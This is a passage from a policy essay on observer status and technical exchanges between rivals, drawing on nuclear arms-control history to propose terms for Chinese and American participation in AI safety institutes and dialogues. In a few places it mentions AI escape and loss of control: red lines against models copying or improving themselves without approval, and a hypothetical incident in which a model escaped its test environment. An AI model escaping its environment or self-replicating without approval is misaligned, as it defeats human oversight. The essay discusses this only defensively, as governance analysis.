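Pakistan has never signed the CTBT, but its diplomats may sit as observers in the closed meetings in Vienna where the signatories plan how to detect nuclear explosions. Many international bodies offer observer status because they give up little by doing so. How much the host and the observer gain depends mostly on the terms.

### Choosing the terms

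Treaties differ in whom they allow to observe their meetings. Under the CTBTO's *Rules of Procedure* (2010), a state that hasn't signed the test ban may attend only if the treaty assigns it a monitoring station. Any state may observe meetings of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, according to UNODA's *Provisional rules of procedure of the Meeting of States Parties* (2022), a draft from the UN's disarmament office. The test-ban rule is stricter, but it ties a non-signatory's access to what it can contribute to monitoring.

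Access to meetings varies just as much. Observers at the CTBTO may attend meetings of the full Commission and all its subsidiary bodies, including the working group on verification described in CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission*. The global tobacco-control treaty admits observers only to public or open sessions, according to WHO FCTC's *Observers to the Conference of the Parties*. A right to attend doesn't necessarily include a right to documents, so access to documents needs a separate rule. The CTBTO's rules require its secretariat to send decisions to members but don't mention sending them to observers.

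Most hosts let observers speak, but not on equal terms with members. At the nuclear ban treaty's meetings, members speak first, followed by states that have signed but not ratified, and then by other observers. Only members have a right of reply, so observers can't prolong an argument.

The host can also ask for something in return. Article 9 of the ban treaty makes observers share the cost of the meetings they attend, while observers at the CTBTO pay only their own expenses. Neither requires an observer to report on its own weapons. An AI body could reasonably ask for more, such as a written promise of confidentiality and a short yearly report on safety tests run by the observer's institutes.

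Finally, the host should decide when the status ends. The Arctic Council, which admitted China as an observer in 2013, asks its observers to restate their interest every four years. They can't become members, because only the eight Arctic states can. An AI body could grant two-year terms and say in advance what a state must do to join fully. Letting a rival's term run out would be a much smaller diplomatic insult than expelling it.

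### What the host gains and risks

The main benefit is information. The host hears a rival's objections while the text can still change, and learns which officials handle the subject and whether they can speak for their government. Regular contact also lets each side correct misunderstandings. American officials spent two years trying to find out what China meant by "intermediate-range" missiles, which a routine meeting of experts might have settled much sooner.

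An observer can also take home everything it hears, so the risk depends on what members discuss in front of it. Obstruction is a smaller danger because an observer can't vote. It can still use up meeting time and lobby members, and where a body decides by consensus, the observer needs to persuade only one member to block a decision. The rival may also present its attendance as proof of responsible behaviour while changing nothing at home.

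Observer status improves safety almost entirely through the information it provides, so a host should be able to name a decision it expects to make better with the rival present.

### Pakistan and the NATO allies

Pakistan seems to have used its observer status at the CTBTO to show sympathy for a treaty it won't sign. It attended a ministerial meeting in Vienna in 2016 and restated its promise not to test, while India and North Korea stayed away, according to Dawn's *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to N-test moratorium*. Two years later, CTBTO officials held their first meeting inside Pakistan, NTI reported. Pakistan hasn't tested since 1998, but neither has India, so it's hard to credit Pakistan's restraint to its observer status. The main gain is probably contact with a country whose ratification the treaty needs to enter into force.

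NATO's members declared their opposition to the nuclear ban treaty in 2021 because it conflicts with the alliance's reliance on nuclear deterrence. The next year Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway nevertheless observed the treaty's first meeting, as did Finland and Sweden, which were applying to join NATO. *NATO and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Knox, 2022) treated their engagement as a sign that NATO was less united than its statements suggested. But Germany and Norway used their speeches to repeat the alliance's position, according to the Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*.

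Attendance then fell. The Netherlands, Finland and Sweden stayed away in 2023, and Belgium announced its attendance only an hour before the first session, according to *Germany says ‘nuclear-armed states’ are subject to different ‘standard’ under international law*. Norway's delegate told that meeting, in a statement published as Norway's *TPNW*, that attending was "not a step towards signing nor ratifying" the treaty. In March 2025 Belgium, Germany and Norway were absent. Albania, the only NATO member to attend, left after the first day. *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Japanese newspaper's report that NATO members had consulted one another and decided not to attend.

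Norway was absent again when the treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 (Teige, 2026, *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks*). The month before, its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, had defended the value of attending disarmament talks. He said that greater threats and the need for NATO unity had kept Norway away in 2025.

None of these NATO observers has joined the treaty. Germany kept voting against the yearly UN resolutions supporting it, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Germany*. The treaty's members didn't soften their views to keep the observers, and on 4 December 2026 they adopted a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

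An observer hasn't promised to attend, so pressure from allies can quickly end its attendance. This could easily happen to an American or Chinese delegation at an AI meeting. A host that values its contacts with the delegation should exchange names and telephone numbers early and keep using them if the delegation stops coming.

### China and the Hague Code

China has kept a greater distance from the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, a voluntary agreement adopted in November 2002. Each year, subscribers describe their missile policies and report the number and general class of missiles they have launched. They also notify one another before launches and promise restraint in developing, testing and deploying missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. By 2021 the code had 143 subscribers, including the United States, Russia and India. China was the main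 missile power outside it, according to *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* (Bondaz, Liu and Maitre, 2021).

China took part in discussions of the draft code but didn't join, saying in 2004 that some of its concerns remained unsolved. It voted for the UN resolutions supporting the code from 2004 to 2008, then abstained from 2010 onwards. In 2011 it said it was willing to keep in touch with the members. Bondaz and colleagues found no public reference to the code by Chinese officials for nearly a decade after that, but they did find that China took part in an off-the-record online seminar on the code in December 2020.

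The code's demand for openness seems to be the main obstacle to China joining. China is fairly open about when it would use nuclear weapons but secretive about how many it has. It tested about 220 ballistic missiles in 2020, by American estimates, and foreign intelligence agencies would know when to watch if it announced such tests in advance. Some Chinese experts also suspect that the code could turn into another export-control group like the Missile Technology Control Regime.

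Yet China and Russia have had an agreement since December 2010 to notify each other of certain launches. It covers only missiles with a range above 2,000 km that one country fires in the other's direction, and either may withhold notice in exceptional cases. The two governments renewed it for ten years in 2020. So China will sometimes give advance notice of a launch if it can choose who receives the notice and which launches require it.

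China objected to the code over disclosure, and observer status wouldn't have removed that objection. If the main goal is early warning of AI accidents, a narrow agreement between two governments may work better than trying to bring a secretive rival into a large group.

### Can taking part change a state?

Supporters of observer status often hope that a rival will gradually come to share the host's concerns. In *Social States* (2008), a study of China in security institutions from 1980 to 2000, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued that something like this can happen and described three ways it can work.

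The simplest is mimicking, in which newcomers copy what others do because they don't yet know how to behave. When China joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1980, it had few arms-control specialists. Over the following years it trained diplomats, involved its weapons scientists and learned to write working papers as other delegations did. These specialists later had a voice in Chinese policy.

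Johnston's second mechanism is social influence. A government changes its conduct to win approval or avoid embarrassment, even if its view of the issue stays the same. The third is persuasion, in which officials change their minds. His main evidence for persuasion comes from the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that began in 1994. Chinese diplomats were initially suspicious of it, but by the late 1990s some of those who worked on it were arguing inside the government that such dialogues served China's security. Johnston relied on interviews and on changes in what Chinese officials said and did.

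Johnston explains China's signature of the CTBT by social influence. A ban would set China back more than the countries that had tested most, and its military had reasons to object. Johnston found no reward or threat large enough to outweigh these drawbacks. But most of the world wanted the treaty, and Chinese leaders wanted their country to look like a responsible major power. As the talks neared their end, China gave up several demands, including an exemption for nuclear explosions in civil engineering.

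China's interests can also explain much of this record. China signed only after it had finished its last series of tests. Because India refused to join, Chinese leaders could expect that the treaty might not enter into force for years. A ban would also restrain India and stop the United States from testing new designs. Blocking the treaty could have damaged China's relations with countries whose trade and investment it needed, so its concern for its reputation may also have been economic.

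Johnston replies that these benefits were too small or uncertain to be decisive, and that Chinese officials talked about image far more than about gains. Their emphasis on image is reasonable evidence, though officials have reason to describe their motives flatteringly. The two explanations are hard to separate because a government that wants to look responsible will usually sign when signing requires it to give up little.

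The Hague Code offers a partial test of social pressure. If such pressure were strong, China should have become more supportive as the code became more popular. Instead it went from voting in favour to abstaining, and it still abstained in 2020, when 176 countries voted for the resolution. Few people outside the field follow those votes, so abstaining probably caused China little embarrassment. Social pressure seems to work only when the government cares about who is watching, and even then it may not overcome military secrecy.

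China also did more than observe in Johnston's cases. It was a full member of the Conference on Disarmament and the ASEAN forum, and it helped negotiate the test ban. An observer has fewer occasions to defend its position or compromise. Johnston's argument suggests that different meetings suit persuasion and social influence. Persuasion is more likely in small, informal groups where the same people return and have some freedom from instructions, while social influence works better when a large audience can see who is holding out. The NATO observers at the ban treaty's meetings had a large audience, but they came with fixed instructions and cared more about their allies' approval than the audience's.

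### The network of AI safety institutes

The closest thing in AI to the CTBTO's technical meetings is a network of government-backed institutes that test advanced models and study their risks. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

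The members have tested models together to find out why different institutes get different results. In the first exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. In a later exercise, led by Singapore, members put more than 6,000 prompts to two openly available models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. A third covered leaks of private information, fraud and cyberattacks involving AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

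After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits the American government's preference for talking about standards and innovation. It could also make Chinese participation a little easier to defend in Washington, since countries can work together on measurement without agreeing on policy.

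The network publishes much of what its members agree. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out common principles, such as stating a test's purpose before running it and reporting methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. The network completed its first guide to good practice around its meeting in Seoul in 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members and mentions guests from industry and civil society, but no Chinese institution.

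China therefore has no known observer role in the network. When the group formed, China also had no national institute to send.

### China's counterpart

That changed in February 2025, when a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the Paris summit. They described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it was a coalition of existing bodies rather than a new agency. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under China's industry ministry.

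The people involved are influential. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, has warned in public that AI could eliminate humanity. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, isn't listed on the association's website, but she has publicly championed the association and written that it has government support.

CnAISDA's authority is much less clear. Singer and colleagues couldn't establish which part of the government supported it, and as of June 2025 they found no sign of separate staff or a budget. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, though several of its members do, and it can't order companies to do anything. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses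 the order.

CnAISDA is also a useful case for Johnston's theory. Chinese scientists learned about the idea of a safety institute from foreign colleagues and the Bletchley summit, then built their own version, which looks like mimicking. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind it are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government supported it mainly to take part in global discussions. International contact may therefore have persuaded some individuals but not the state.

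A host shouldn't expect CnAISDA to speak or make promises for the Chinese government, but CnAISDA could still find the right experts. For a technical workshop, it would make sense to ask for people from the member institutions that test models, and to invite an official separately if the subject requires one. One member, BAAI, is on an American export blacklist, which complicates inviting its staff, but the blacklist generally doesn't stop Americans from discussing published research. Singapore has already worked with BAAI on finding weaknesses in models, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations.

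### The International AI Safety Report

Chinese experts already take part in the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned after the Bletchley summit to summarise the scientific evidence on AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads it. For the first edition, published in January 2025, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI was one of the writers.

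The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared on 3 February 2026. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. Time magazine reported that China backed it but the United States, which had supported the first edition, declined to.

Neither decision created any obligations, since the report recommends no particular policy, and American researchers could still contribute. But American companies build many of the models the report describes, and the American government's testers have seen some of them before release. Without official support, the writers may find it harder to learn what those companies and testers know, and American officials may pay less attention to the findings.

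### Which AI meetings to open

The network could admit Chinese observers to some of its work with little danger, because China can already read the results. The observers would mainly gain the chance to ask questions. Members would learn how Chinese institutes test models, which Singer and colleagues say is sometimes unclear to outsiders. Members could then judge how far to trust a Chinese safety report on a model that their citizens are downloading.

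| Meeting | Admit a rival's observers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public sessions and briefings on published guides | Yes | They reveal almost nothing new |
| Workshops on terms, report templates and statistics | Yes | Common methods let each side compare the other's results |
| Tests of ordinary harms in different languages | Yes, on openly available models | Native speakers spot errors, and no company secrets are involved |
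| Methods for drawing out a model's full abilities | Case by case | The same methods can make a model more capable |
| Detailed results on biological, chemical or cyber dangers | No | They could help someone build a weapon or plan an attack |
| Weaknesses that developers haven't fixed | No | An observer could exploit them before the repair |
| Tests of unreleased models | No | Companies might stop giving the institutes access |
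| Members' discussions of policy towards the rival | No | Members need to be able to speak frankly |

Canada's institute makes a similar distinction even for evaluators who aren't dealing with a rival. In an essay that AISI summarises, it favours openness about a test's purpose and methods but would withhold sensitive details, such as weapons data and ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Methods for drawing out a model's abilities are the hardest case. Evaluators need them to avoid underestimating the model, but American policymakers already worry that technical cooperation could improve China's military or other dangerous capabilities. The host could admit observers to a discussion of general principles and close the session when members turn to a particular technique.

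Holding open and closed sessions on different days would help, because asking one delegation to leave the room could cause a quarrel. The first invitation could cover a single workshop, and members could set a later date to decide whether they learned anything useful from it.

The United States could ask to observe the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on similar terms. American officials would learn early about technical standards that dozens of countries might adopt. China would gain some prestige from their presence, so Washington might send technical staff from its testing institute rather than a senior official, and ask to see draft standards before agreeing to attend.

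## Technical dialogues: what rivals' experts can safely share

Experts from rival countries can work together even when neither government has joined a regime or sent an observer to one. Cold War seismologists worked this way to develop much of the system now used to detect nuclear tests. A later programme between American and Chinese weapons laboratories collapsed in 1999 amid accusations of spying, and the two countries have never fully restored it.

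### Trials that became a monitoring network

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could jointly detect and identify seismic events. Governments were still far from agreeing to ban underground nuclear tests, but the group could design a monitoring system without settling whether they should.

The experts tested their designs by running them. In their first large trial, in 1984, 37 countries sent in seismic readings over the circuits that weather services use to exchange data, according to *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*. Analysts in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm located each event and sent their lists back to all the participants.

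In 1987 the Group of Scientific Experts agreed on a second trial, in which countries would exchange both brief measurements and waveforms, the full recordings of the ground shaking. Waveforms mattered for trust between rivals because they let analysts check a measurement instead of relying on whoever made it. Experts from the United States, the Soviet Union and China all contributed national studies to the group, as did experts from India, Pakistan and Iran, which have not ratified the test ban.

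The third trial began full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating the CTBT, so they could base their monitoring rules on a system that already worked. According to North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, the trial ran until 20 February 2000, when the treaty's data centre in Vienna took over.

Ringdal (1996) wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four detection methods, and gave the group much of the credit. He had an interest in saying so, because he was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years of its existence (Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*). Seismologists also studied earthquakes, so their methods would have improved without the group. But they would have had little reason to agree on common formats or run a global data centre, and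 without the trials the network would probably have started years later.

The exchange had an obvious drawback, because a government that knows what a network can detect also knows roughly how small a secret test has to be to go undetected. But its weapons designers learn nothing about building a bomb.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In October 1985 Yevgeny Velikhov, a senior Soviet scientist, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet government would let foreigners place seismometers around its main nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already promoting a similar idea. Neither he nor von Hippel had authority to speak for the US government, which was still testing nuclear weapons.

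On 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three monitoring stations around each country's main nuclear test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the stations were meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, and to collect data for estimating the size of tests more accurately. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, reports that the first station in Kazakhstan was in place six weeks later, on 9 July.

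In the Los Angeles Times article *Seismology Experts*, one of the American seismologists said he strongly suspected that the Soviets had motives other than science, but thought the experiments would still be valuable. He was probably right on both counts. The Soviet Union had paused its own tests and wanted the United States to do the same, so foreign instruments near an idle test site were good publicity. The instruments also produced useful data. In September 1987, the two teams set off three large chemical explosions in the region, which helped them measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. Specialists later ranked the stations inside the Soviet Union among the most important improvements in American estimates of Soviet tests.

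Gorbachev was already relaxing Soviet secrecy before the seismologists visited Semipalatinsk, and they would never have got near the site otherwise, so they shouldn't be credited with opening up the Soviet Union. This is another example of the screening problem. Still, the visit gave outsiders good evidence that Soviet policy had changed, because a government that meant to hide its tests would have taken a considerable risk by allowing it.

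### Measuring each other's explosions

The two governments then did something similar themselves. At their December 1987 summit in Washington, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to design a Joint Verification Experiment to help settle how to check the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). Each country would explode a nuclear device at its own test site while a team from the other country measured the explosion with the team's own equipment, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

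The American explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and yielded nearly 150 kilotons. The Soviet one followed near Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and published estimates put its yield at about 115 kilotons.

The United States favoured a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole close to the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom upwards, and instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens. Scientists use this to work out the shock wave's speed through the rock and then calculate the yield. The Soviet side preferred seismic stations, which don't require foreigners to visit every test. The experiment let both sides compare the two methods on the same explosions.

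A yield measured beside the bomb also helped seismologists correct their formulas for Soviet rock. With the hard-rock formula given earlier, a 115-kiloton explosion should have a magnitude of about 6.0:

4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(115) ≈ 6.0

The earlier dispute over Soviet tests arose from a formula based on Nevada's rock, which needs a lower constant. If an analyst wrongly uses 4.15 for the Soviet site, the same magnitude gives a yield of about 290 kilotons, and a legal test looks like a gross violation.

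After the second explosion, Reagan said in a statement archived by the Reagan Library that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use. The experiment helped bring the threshold treaty into force, but it didn't bring the governments closer to agreeing on whether to stop testing. After the Nevada explosion, the chief American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said that the United States would need nuclear tests for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

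Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result of the work there was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. He later became Russia's minister of atomic energy. When the Soviet Union broke up and Americans worried about the safety of its warheads, some of the scientists on each side already knew one another.

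### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says that an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

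Two decades later, China asked for the same help through Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who visited its test site at Lop Nur in 1982. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that American officials refused, saying that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it. That reading is debatable. The treaty forbids giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping states that lack them to make them, but China already had its own and was asking for a way to lock them. By 1994 Los Alamos thought that Russia might have supplied the technology instead.

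Making nuclear weapons safer can create new dangers, because a government that trusts the locks on its warheads may keep more of them ready to fire. Sharing an AI safety method poses the same problem, because a developer may use a more reliable model in riskier settings.

### Los Alamos and its Chinese visitors

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, helped create the exchanges with China, so he is both the best witness to them and an advocate for them. Contacts began with a Chinese scientific delegation in 1978, and the Chinese became remarkably open. In June 1990, five Americans toured Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. Only two were weapons scientists from Los Alamos. The other three worked in or with foreign intelligence, and Hecker says their hosts knew this.

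The State Department authorised a formal programme in July 1994. Hecker wanted it to include basic physics and weapons safety, because joint research had built trust with Russian laboratories. American officials limited it to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and had six agencies supervise it. They also refused a Chinese request to see the Nevada test site in return for the visit to Lop Nur.

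The main subject was how to guard and count plutonium and enriched uranium so that nobody could steal them unnoticed. The two sides held five major workshops in the programme's first two years. In June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how alarms, measuring instruments and record-keeping could work as one system. They also discussed export controls and ways of verifying arms agreements.

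The Americans learned a good deal in return. They concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at a single point. China seemed to rely on careful handling instead. In March 1994 Du Xiangwan, a senior weapons scientist, also told Hecker that China would sign the test ban, but only after a few more tests, which it did in 1996. The Chinese were not always so frank. When Hecker visited their main weapons laboratory in October 1994, its staff carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur the same week without telling him.

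### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate the launch of American satellites on Chinese rockets. Washington had used those launches to reward China's missile pledges. Spratt writes in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that three rockets failed over 38 months, and that technology passed to China through accident investigations the State Department hadn't licensed. Two American satellite companies later paid $14 million and $32 million over export violations. Explaining why a rocket failed helps its owner build a better one, and the same technology can be used to carry a warhead.

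Cox's committee turned to the weapons laboratories in October 1998. In 1995 a Chinese informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan with documents containing details of the W88, an advanced American submarine warhead, and some information on other warheads. The committee concluded that China had stolen design secrets of the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. It released a public version of its findings on 25 May 1999 (Disarmament Diplomacy, *China Nuclear Spying Allegations*, 1999).

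By then the story had reached the newspapers, and Los Alamos had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised for his long detention in solitary confinement. Hecker still considers Lee's breaches of security very serious.

A panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence in April 1999. According to Hecker, the panel confirmed that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying. It thought this had probably helped Chinese designers concentrate on the most promising approaches, but believed China had used the information to improve its own designs rather than copy American ones. It found no sign yet of stolen secrets in the weapons China had deployed. It also advised the government to assess the benefits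 of laboratory contacts before giving them up.

Other critics went further. In *The Cox Committee Report*, the Stanford scholars Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) found that the committee had made errors of fact and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky objected that the committee had listed the losses from scientific contact without weighing them against the gains. Cox's office published a reply to Panofsky. The American Institute of Physics (1999) thought both the committee and the press had tended to exaggerate China's nuclear capability.

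The theft was therefore real, but nobody has shown that the exchange programme was responsible. The formal programme is an unlikely source because the informant appeared in 1995 and the first workshops took place in 1996, though the dates don't rule out the earlier visits. Hecker also weakens his own case by saying he believes Chinese visitors were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories trained scientists, organised research and kept warheads reliable without testing them. China's weapons laboratory later rebuilt itself on broadly American lines. No classification rule would have stopped visitors from learning how the American laboratories worked, and that knowledge may have been the most valuable thing they took home.

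### What ended and what survived

China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories after the Cox Report, and American officials and members of Congress also discouraged contact. In 2003 and 2004 both laboratories wanted to resume contact. The Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and no administration ever sent the letter.

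The demand was partly personal. Many people in China had believed the Cox Report, and Hecker heard that some of the country's most honoured weapons scientists felt humiliated when even their relatives assumed they had relied on stolen designs.

Work with China's civilian nuclear institutes later resumed. In 2004 Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him that nuclear terrorism wasn't a problem in China, but after several visits and workshops they took it more seriously. Before the 2008 Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities holding large amounts of radioactive material. China would have tightened security for the Games anyway, but the Americans supplied methods and equipment it might have lacked. Hecker believes the improvements also spread to China's weapons sites, but he admits that his side lost the direct contacts that could have confirmed this.

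Russian weapons scientists, meanwhile, kept working with their Chinese counterparts. Their exchanges seem to have focused on weapons-relevant science rather than security, and were still going on in 2020, according to a letter from the head of China's weapons laboratory. The United States therefore lost much of its view of the Chinese programme when China broke with the American laboratories, but China still had access to foreign expertise. The United States had earlier refused to let Chinese scientists see the Nevada site, and thirty years later it was asking China for reciprocal visits.

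Rivalry has derailed official work between China and the United States on nuclear security (NTI, 2026), but unofficial talks have filled some of the gap. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes technical projects that Stanford ran with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. Chinese and American experts met again in July 2026 at the training centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier (NTI, 2026).

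These meetings can also change who advises a government. Medeiros, whose thesis traced China's missile pledges, found that conferences with foreigners helped build a community of arms-control specialists in China. Sun Xiangli, a master's student at a Beijing weapons institute in the 1990s, later spent time at Stanford and now directs arms-control research for China's weapons laboratory. Foreign contact probably wasn't the only reason for careers like hers, since China also needed negotiators once it joined the talks in Geneva. And better specialists don't necessarily produce different policies. Hecker cites a 2020 review in which Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, found that unofficial nuclear dialogues had improved each country's understanding of the other but led to no lasting change in policy.

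### Four kinds of AI safety work

Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers mostly from Western universities and institutes, asked which kinds of technical AI safety work rivals could share. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and China has been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers since 2017. A government that bans an official exchange may therefore be stopping work that universities already do regularly.

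They look for four dangers. The work might make AI more capable for everyone, including people who would misuse it. It might help the rival more than it helps the host. It might expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid that researchers study in order to predict AI-assisted cyberattacks. And it might give the rival an opportunity for sabotage, such as hiding a flaw in shared software.

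| Area | Main danger | How to reduce it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to prove a claim about a model, its data or its computing power | Inspectors see sensitive hardware; a hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance | Check only agreed facts; develop the tools in public and pay people to find flaws | Better suited to cooperation |
| Protocols: written rules and good practice, including incident reports | States push standards that favour their own companies | Write down only what both sides already know | Better suited |
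| Infrastructure: shared software or computing power | Either side uses it to build more capable or harmful systems | Share testing software rather than access to national systems | Harder |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can do | Methods for drawing out abilities also improve models | Work on test reliability and less sensitive harms | Harder |

Parts of both harder areas look fairly safe, and Bucknall and colleagues don't tell governments to avoid them. Sharing the software for running tests reveals much less than sharing the tests themselves.

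They rank the areas by risk and leave the benefits for later work. This matters a great deal for protocols, which rate as low-risk largely because the parties write down what they already know. For the same reason, neither side may learn much. Sharing a bland set of principles could carry the least risk and still make no one safer. Protocols are worthwhile when they lead to some new action, such as reporting accidents that companies would otherwise keep quiet.

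Verification could be extremely useful, but the methods that arms control would need most are immature. To prove how much computing power a company used to train a model, engineers may have to understand its chips in detail, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The 1988 explosions suggest a way to reduce the risk of revealing sensitive details. The visitors brought their own instruments to measure a single quantity that the host already knew, at a place and time the host had chosen. An AI equivalent might begin with an old model in a data centre built for the purpose, so that engineers could test the measuring method before anyone had to open a working laboratory to visitors.

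RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It suggests that American experts might do best to discuss risk-management protocols and incident reporting and avoid technical matters. It also argues that cooperation in a future crisis may depend on contact now, as it did with the nuclear locks. Bucknall and colleagues agree about protocols but would also include technical research on verification in the discussions. Their approach seems better for a regime that will eventually need verification, since the seismologists' trials took two decades to produce a working network.

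Incident reports aren't always safe to share either, as the failed rocket launches show. A report that a model escaped its test environment can warn other developers, but a full explanation of how it escaped and how engineers fixed the problem might teach a rival to build more capable agents. Experts can agree in advance to report what happened and what immediate steps others should take, and to withhold the diagnosis until someone has reviewed it.

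The exchanges with Los Alamos also suggest that Bucknall and colleagues' list should give more attention to know-how about running an institution. Some of this know-how is worth sharing in AI. If China copied a government testing institute's methods for getting early access to models, both countries would probably be safer, but if it learned how a leading American company organises its largest training projects, it would mainly gain capability. Visits to testing institutes are therefore much better than tours of the companies' research departments.

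### Unofficial AI safety dialogues

The best-known unofficial talks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or substantially helping anyone to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September they called for joint research on verification, and Bucknall and colleagues cite that call as a reason to study verification. Yoshua Bengio has taken part in the dialogues and co-wrote the paper, and two of its authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues.

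The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference that included researchers from American and Chinese institutions and from leading AI companies. It lists research priorities in three groups: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them after release. Its main argument for cooperation is that competitors can share some safety research without losing commercial advantage, because all of them suffer when one has an accident.

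It is hard to name a model that a company delayed, or a rule that a government adopted, because of either initiative. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's safety framework of July 2025 also uses the term "red lines", and Xi Jinping warned in 2026 that AI could escape human control. Both fit the dialogues' message, but the dialogues may have had little to do with either. Scientists had been giving similar warnings for years, and the Seoul commitments had already called for companies to set limits on risk.

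The dialogues may have done more to bring together people who advise governments. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan took part in them and then helped found CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. If the nuclear case is a guide, such contacts could take ten years or more to affect policy, a long time for a technology that changes every few months. The organisers could look for earlier results by asking participants to take home one specific proposal from each meeting, such as a test their own institute will run, and report at the next meeting whether it happened.

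### How to sort a proposed exchange

Suppose a Chinese institute asks an American one to share its methods for testing whether a model could help someone carry out a biological attack, or an American institute asks the same of a Chinese one. The following steps would help either side answer the request.

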